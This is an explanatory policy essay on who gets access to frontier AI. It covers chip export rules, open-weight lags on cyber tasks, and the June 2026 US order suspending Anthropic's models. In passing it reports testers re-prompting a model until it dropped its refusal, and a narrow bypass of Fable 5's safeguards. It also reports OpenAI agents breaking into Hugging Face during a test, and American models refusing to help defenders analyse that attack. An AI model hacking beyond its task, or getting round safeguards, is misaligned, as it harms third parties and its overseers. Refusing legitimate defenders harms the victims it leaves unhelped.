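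Belfield expects governments to join partly because they would not want another country to become a "compute haven", where developers could escape the rules as companies escape taxes in a tax haven. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that it would divide countries into those that may have the technology and those that may not. He replies that existing export controls already do this, and that his agreement would at least offer a country such as China a way to earn access. He concedes, though, that China would probably not be in the certifying agency, at least at first.

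The reward would also be of little use to a country without the electricity or engineers to run a large data centre. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the conditions, and they are probably the kind of country his agreement would influence most. He acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train strong models with far less computing.

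A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would control chips mainly to stop dangerous development. Governments would have to keep their AI chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor, and give 14 days' notice before moving any, even within the country. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Under these rules, a university would gain little independence from having its own chips.

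Certification also depends on knowing what makes AI safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers consider AI model testing an immature science, and that the UK's AISI has said its tests can't certify that a system is safe. Inspectors could more easily check whether a country licenses its data centres and can account for its chips. A certificate would therefore be better evidence that a government can enforce rules than that the models built there are harmless.

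### What the United States did with its chips

American export rules are the closest existing example of either scheme because they affect buyers worldwide. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and China and others under US arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out. The rule would also have controlled exports of some model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious people while giving access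 to countries and organisations that accepted certain safety and security measures.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration later launched the American AI Export Program.

The United States then relaxed some of its chip export controls on China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began considering sales of certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covered chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of each product at half the volume that goes to American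 customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Remote use had become the main gap in the export controls. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that companies that could not buy advanced chips because they were based in China had been renting them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

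The new rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Europe starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner may need a new licence for chips it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

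The US government is therefore trying to use the law to regain the control that a supplier gives up by shipping a chip, but it may not succeed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that Congress has not passed a bill that would extend the rules to that service.

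The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to prohibited users. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month.

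### Safety, market share or rivalry?

One way to judge these measures is by whether a country could get more chips by adopting better safety rules. It could under the proposals by Trager and Belfield, and to some extent under the Diffusion Rule, which would have given better access to buyers who accepted security measures. But a country's tier depended largely on its relations with Washington, so the rule served rivalry with China at least as much as safety.

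Dropping the rule and promoting exports served the goal of American market share. BIS (2026) still describes export promotion as policy, saying in its press release on the November rule that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Among the conditions for selling chips to China, screening remote users is a security measure, while the volume cap and the priority for American customers protect supply at home. China gained a way to buy some advanced chips, as Belfield had hoped, but it did not have to adopt any AI safety rules to get them.

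The November rule mainly serves America's rivalry with China. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends mostly on where its customers are based. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Brazil can't get off the list by regulating AI well, because the American objection is about smuggling. The embargoed group also includes very poor countries such as Haiti and the Central African Republic (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), though few companies there are likely to want 750 advanced chips.

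Rivalry and safety can overlap. If a hostile government would use the chips to plan attacks, withholding them makes other people safer. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which makes sense for safety. But it does little to stop the extortion gang, which can do a lot of harm with far fewer than 750 chips. The government also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which are much harder to recover than chips. It had other ways to restrict models, as it had shown with its order against Anthropic in June, but a policy aimed mainly at dangerous capabilities would probably have focused more on weights.

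### Knowing how to build and knowing how to test

Some expertise, such as knowledge of a better algorithm, helps people train stronger models. Other expertise helps people test models for dangerous abilities or protect models from theft. A donor worried about proliferation might teach testing and security freely but withhold training secrets.

Training secrets can undermine controls on chips. Trager and colleagues imagine an advance that makes computing ten times more efficient. Someone who learned of it could do with 750 chips what used to take 7,500, and customs officers would not detect the change.

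Safety inspectors might spread AI companies' technical secrets. Trager and colleagues want national regulators, rather than the international organisation they propose, to inspect the leading companies. They note that some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The organisation would still need some technical knowledge to set standards. Testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism may not require any company's secrets. Setting the computing threshold above which a model needs a licence is harder, because the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Regulators might estimate the improvement from how much computing each model used and how well it scored, without learning how the algorithms work.

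If that fails, a government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons. Other countries would have to trust the recommendation, and those that suspect the leading states of protecting their own companies may not.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers the problem from the side of the countries that hold the information. The UK and US institutes have closer contact with leading AI companies than most of their counterparts in the international network of AI safety institutes. Thurnherr asks whether the information they might share contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build stronger AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, Thurnherr recommends sharing it. If either is yes, the institutes should keep it from the network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. The remaining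 cases need to be decided individually.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing models and managing risk | Detailed testing methods | Test results for models not yet released |
| Software for running tests | Test results for released models | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Unfinished safety research | Weights, private datasets and secret algorithms |
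| Lessons about running an institute | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Much of the information in the last two columns is about safety, and it is sensitive. To test whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to learn how to draw out that ability, and their method could help someone misuse the model. The results could alert malicious people to uses they had not considered. A detailed report of a break-in at an AI company could show thieves how to steal its next model. Research that makes AI safer also often makes it more reliable, and so more useful to everyone.

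These limits most affect institutes with little experience. An institute in a poorer country could learn from the shared standards which dangers to test for, but it might not learn how to bring out an ability that a model does not show at first. It could then run the test correctly and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Thurnherr's paper covers the drawbacks and benefits for Britain and the United States, so it does not settle how much risk they should accept to prevent that mistake elsewhere.

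Thurnherr would hold back test results before a model's release but consider sharing them afterwards, when doing so causes less commercial harm. Dividing the information more finely would also help, since a summary of a test result may be harmless when the full record is not. Even trusted allies have reason not to share everything, because if every institute used the same tests, they would all miss the same problems.

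Knowledge of how to protect models may be the safest kind to share, as long as it describes good practice and not a particular company's weaknesses. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably be enough to stop criminal groups. A government that plans to host a powerful model needs the same protections as these companies. A donor could pay for security training first, and send the weights only after the government passes a security inspection.

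## Does restricting access help if the capability spreads anyway?

A security inspection makes theft less likely, but it can't stop another company from building an equally capable model and publishing the weights. If an extortion gang can download that model a few months later, denying a hospital in a poorer country access to the original delays the gang by only those months. The delay may still be worthwhile, depending on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

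### Ways around the owner

Open-weight rivals are the most visible way for a capability to spread without its owner's consent. Chinese laboratories now lead in releasing open-weight models, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank, and the identity checks and filters that American companies apply to their own customers don't affect those models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes hacking tests on two Chinese models in which safeguards caused little trouble. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, so the testers tried again until it complied.

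Capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, as Stanford did with Alpaca. Imitators can learn only from the answers they collect, which may limit what they copy. In July 2026, testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far weaker than the leading American models at writing exploits, and a headline in The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why. This is a conjecture about one model, but if it is right, the filters that stop a hosted model from helping a gang also deprive imitators of useful training material.

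Training also becomes cheaper over time, so groups that couldn't afford to develop a capability when it was new may be able to reproduce it later.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the delay that restricting access creates. But the stolen capability won't necessarily reach a gang. A government that stole a model to gain an advantage would have good reason to keep it secret, while a criminal might sell copies or post them online. Nobody can measure this risk well, because the owner may never notice a theft.

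### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many standard tests into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

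The test was lenient. Epoch's researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. They said the true lag may be longer, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

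AISI tested only computer security. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI trusted the network result less because it had only a few simulations. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to sustain a long plan. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

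Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the lag on hacking tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for the same model. These lags are much shorter than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023, so the time to prepare has probably shrunk.

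An average can hide sudden jumps at the frontier, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had prematurely concluded that open models made it pointless to argue about restricting Mythos. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, had just found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's tools at detecting one common type of flaw, at about an eighth of the cost. But in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, he said that Mythos stood out for producing working exploits, adding, "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

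Open models made progress on exploits soon afterwards, and one nearly caught up with Mythos on a test that Anthropic reported in September. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to vetted users.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. In November the testing company Vals reported a narrower gap in simulated break-ins, with a restricted OpenAI model achieving about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. Each attempt cost $17–46 with OpenAI's model and $2–3 with DeepSeek's, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the Vals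 tests based on a *WIRED* article.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

Suppose a company spends $100 million on the computing to train the first model with some dangerous capability. The cost of reproducing that capability depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

| Time since the first model | If costs fall threefold a year | If costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 million | $100 million |
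| 1 year | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 years | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 years | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 years | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

A group with $1 million to spend would have to wait a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. The slower rate is close to an estimate Ho and colleagues cited in 2023 of a tenfold fall every two years.

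Epoch AI's data show how uncertain estimates are of how fast the computing needed to match a given model falls. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and used about a sixth as much computing. That is a fall of a little under threefold a year, before counting any drop in chip prices. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was less than six months older, with about an eleventh of the estimated computing. That would imply a fall of more than a hundredfold a year, but the comparison is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative and a company that follows others can save money by copying published methods. The figures also leave out salaries and failed experiments.

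Falling costs can't explain a lag of only four months. In that time, the $100 million would fall to $69 million at the slower rate and $55 million at the faster one, still far beyond a gang's means. Open models follow so quickly because well-funded companies train them. The gang only has to download one and pay to run it, on hardware that is also getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

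Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in 2023 that efficiency gains also move the leaders forward. After two years, a company still spending $100 million would get what would have cost $900 million at the start if efficiency improved at the slower rate, or $3.6 billion at the faster one. The leading companies can therefore stay ahead even as older capabilities spread, and defenders who use their models may keep an advantage over the gang. But the older capability is still dangerous, because a better model elsewhere doesn't protect a hospital running five-year-old software.

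### The case against open release, three years on

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that open-source practices had brought large net benefits in most software and AI development, because outsiders can inspect the work, progress is faster and no single company controls it. But they expected that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

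Publishing ordinary software helps defenders because volunteers find flaws and everyone can install the repair. Seger and colleagues argued that AI models are different. Malicious users can remove a model's safeguards or add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, and they have no reason to install a safer version. Repairing a model's faults is also slow and difficult. Seger and colleagues recommended releasing models in stages, giving researchers special access, and having governments enforce safety measures where the stakes are high.

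Warnings about safeguards were right, at least for the open models that AISI and Irregular tested in 2026. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. The largest American companies mostly followed the advice to restrict their strongest models. Meta, a leading advocate of open release in 2023, offered its Muse Spark model through an API in April 2026.

Restraint by one group of companies does little to stop the spread if another group publishes its models. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, so Chinese developers aren't indifferent to the danger, but a company that found a serious problem would need much longer to fix it.

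Seger and colleagues thought a dangerous model might become safe to publish as society became more resilient. On that view, a restriction is worth keeping while people build the defences that will make it unnecessary.

### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy for keeping catastrophic AI capabilities from terrorists and other malicious groups. They recommended tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into AI systems so that they don't help with attacks.

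Thieves can get a capability without waiting for it to spread, and securing model weights could prevent this. Tracking chips and restricting their export do little to stop a gang that needs only a few, and safeguards work mainly on hosted models. None of these measures prevents a company from publishing its own model unless its government intervenes, so the strategy would need cooperation from China.

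In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that society isn't ready for them. But she argues that policy should not aim to keep a capability scarce forever. She distinguishes restricting the frontier, which moves, from restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can hope to track the few groups able to build the largest computing clusters, but a fixed capability becomes cheaper every year, so more people can obtain it.

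She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Stopping the spread of a given AI capability would likewise require increasingly intrusive surveillance and become less effective over time. Even with uranium as a bottleneck, nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

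Toner proposes using the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare defences. For computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Governments could lengthen the buffer by supporting modest delays in open release and by investing in forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts earlier.

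Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They warned that controls on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and block good uses along with harmful ones. They wanted governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup within a day has adapted in this sense, even if it can't keep attackers out.

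Toner's approach fits the evidence on spread better than an indefinite ban does, but it depends on people building defences quickly. She acknowledged that the buffer might be too short, or the defences too hard to build. That warning now looks more serious, because she wrote of a couple of years between a capability needing a world-class computing cluster and running on a laptop, while open models now trail the frontier in computer security by four to seven months.

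Toner says that when she presses advocates of non-proliferation, many turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, protection against theft by China, and time for defenders. Much of the remaining dispute is then about how long to restrict a model and who gets access during the delay.

### Giving defenders the tools at once

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction already does more harm than good. He says defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He also expects defenders to gain more from AI, since skilled attackers can break into almost any organisation without it. He therefore recommends that companies make their strongest models widely available, while monitoring use and responding quickly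 to abuse.

He also wants American companies to publish stronger open models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but worries more that companies in democratic countries will end up running their systems on Chinese models that Beijing could influence.

An incident that July showed how restrictions can hinder defenders. During an internal OpenAI test, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*, leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its vetted programme, which solved the problem in this case but might not help a less prominent victim in time.

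Saxe's numerical argument is strongest for widely used software. It is weaker for a hospital with unusual software, because the hospital benefits little from the thousands of defenders elsewhere and one small gang can attack many such hospitals. Saxe's point about skilled attackers doesn't apply to such a gang, which may be unable to finish an attack without AI.

He also expects attackers to avoid hosted models because companies monitor them. But the Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had used a hosted model. That case weakens his prediction but supports his preference for monitored access. Companies can't monitor use in the same way with the open models he wants American companies to publish.

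His proposal would most help legitimate users who can act quickly. The evidence doesn't show that opening everything at once would help slower users.

### What a few months are worth in computer security

There is some evidence that defenders use a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines whether firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more flaws. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would have predicted, or about 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%.

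The smaller figure may be the better guide, because those firms probably resemble the Glasswing members more closely. Anthropic chose the members, so they may have been improving faster anyway. The study also counts only the flaws that firms disclosed, so it doesn't show how many repairs customers installed.

A repair protects a hospital only once its staff have installed it. Suppose a software company gets access to a restricted model, finds a flaw with it by the end of month one, and publishes a repair by the end of month three, which the hospital installs by the end of month six. If an equally capable open model appears at the end of month seven, the hospital has been protected for a month. If the model appears at the end of month four, attackers have two months to exploit the flaw. Estimates of how long open models take to catch up with restricted ones are too uncertain for the hospital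 to know which to expect.

AI also makes published security fixes more useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. A software company that uses the delay to find and fix thousands of flaws may therefore leave customers who are slow to update worse off, unless it also gets updates to them faster.

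A delay of a few months can help a great deal with software that updates automatically, but it does almost nothing for hospital machines that nobody can switch off for maintenance. The length of the delay also depends on whether other companies restrict access. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing. If OpenAI had offered that ability without restrictions, Anthropic's caution would have delayed its spread by less than three months.

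### What they are worth in biology

AISI warns against applying its estimate to other fields, and no similar measurement appears to exist for biological capabilities. Epoch's general estimate of a four-month lag is a weak guide here, because biology depends on specialised knowledge that developers can filter out of training data. If open-weight developers filtered it well, the lag could be longer.

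A delay of months helps less in biology because the defences take longer to build. Governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders or buy more protective equipment fairly quickly, but Toner's list also includes universal flu vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, which may take years to develop. Software companies can also fix a vulnerability by sending out an update, and there is no equivalent for human immunity.

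Delaying the spread of a capability would still be worthwhile for any attacks it prevents in the meantime, and a single release of a dangerous virus could do far more damage than most computer attacks. It is unclear how many attacks a delay would prevent, because the laboratory evidence on novices is inconclusive.

Preparation can begin before a model is released. Toner argued in 2025 that researchers could already foresee models able to help novices create known pathogens, so the period for preparing for that capability had begun. Governments have had more than a year since then, several times the general lag between closed and open models.

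### Countries that wait outside

The lag also limits what an excluded country loses. If open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, a security team that can't get a restricted American model can download one about as good as the frontier was that long ago. ORF Middle East suggests that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in most countries in the near term, since the American companies have approved only a few hundred organisations for their strongest models.

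The delay from restricting access doesn't help everyone equally. Glasswing members can search their software for flaws before attackers have a comparable model. A hospital outside the programme gets its first strong model on the same day as a criminal gang. The gang can use it at once, while the hospital still has to find the money, train its technicians and test the repairs. During the delay, the hospital is also exposed to any government or thief that already has the capability.

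The hospital can still benefit if the members' repairs reach it. The Glasswing study also found a possible indirect benefit, since independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws moved from the members' software to other companies' products. The hospital may use some of those products.

A restriction of a few months is easiest to justify when the capability is dangerous on the day of release and its owner uses the time to repair software that poorer countries use and to give those countries' defenders access. If the owner only keeps the defenders out, they lose months of preparation, and attackers with open models catch up anyway.

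## Who decides which countries get access?

For most of 2026, AI companies chose which defenders could use their strongest models. In June the US government overrode Anthropic's choice for 18 days and based access on nationality.

### The order and its reversal

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners.

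At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

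Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Checking nationality would have been hard even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models into their internal tools, sales software and automated agents. A request from an American company's server may have started with an employee abroad.

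Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities, saying his department had assessed the "diversion risks". The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

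### The stated reason and the reported ones

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what those users might do with them.

News reports gave a more specific trigger for the order. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was involved in the company's exchanges with the government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, mentions a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained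 access to restricted models. That would be the more serious problem for Mythos 5, because an intruder using a vetted customer's account would not need to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic discussed only the bypass in its posts about the order.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass like this justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

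Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in tests over the next two weeks, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave a foreign intelligence service no uplift, since it could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

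Loveless (2026) writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities can reasonably stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good argument for a short pause, because nobody can know on the first day how far a new bypass reaches. It weakens with each day that passes without anyone showing that the bypass unlocks something dangerous.

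Some observers suspected that the government had ordered restrictions on Anthropic because of a grudge. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk. But the government also restricted OpenAI in June, though by request rather than by order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and gave officials the partners' details. It called this a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that safety testing was a good idea but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

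### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the method is not new but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

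Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds, a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries. The regulation is an odd basis for an order that covered Canadians and Kenyans.

The harder question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner asks its model a question and gets an answer. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable's users never see its weights or code. The government could reply that access does transfer the technology, because a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. The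 essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software with enough effort, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country still exempt the finished program.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order had at least a plausible legal framework. He has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item, but Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

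An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later but still claimed the authority to impose them. Its November rule on renting out chips abroad also treats remote use as something it can license, although WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it that power.

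If each answer from a hosted model counts as an export, the US government can stop the model from helping a foreign hospital whenever it chooses, no matter how careful the company running it has been.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

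Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale covers how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Such a scale would give officials a better basis for action than a phone call, but it would be used to judge the products of the companies drafting it.

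The government's internal process was limited. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its legal authority, its technical evaluation and its criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure in the export law. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

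### How other countries reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone, telling reporters two days after the order that Canadians would be at fault only if they failed to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a wake-up call for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage. The G7 leaders met in France a few days later. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" that non-American users were treated differently.

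In early July a European Commission spokesman said the EU still hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about using Mythos and already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He also said European laws were not up for negotiation, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for the model and for trusted partners to help set the controls, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

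At first only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations of Mythos, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). AI access was barely on the official agenda when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, though Estonia's cyber ambassador argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

Most of the reported reactions came from governments the US already considers partners. Poorer countries had at least as much at stake, because fewer of them have a domestic AI company to fall back on. Anthropic has partnered with Tata Consultancy Services to provide Claude to 50,000 of the Indian company's employees in 56 countries. A future order like June's could cut off nearly all of them at once if it covered the model they use. China's AI cooperation organisation, which promises open-source AI, may have looked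 more attractive after the order, though China had proposed it the year before.

### After July

Fable 5 became available again worldwide, but restricted access abroad recovered more slowly. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 again. By November, foreign security teams could apply for access through Anthropic's verification programmes without waiting for a diplomatic deal, but the Commerce Department could still block this.

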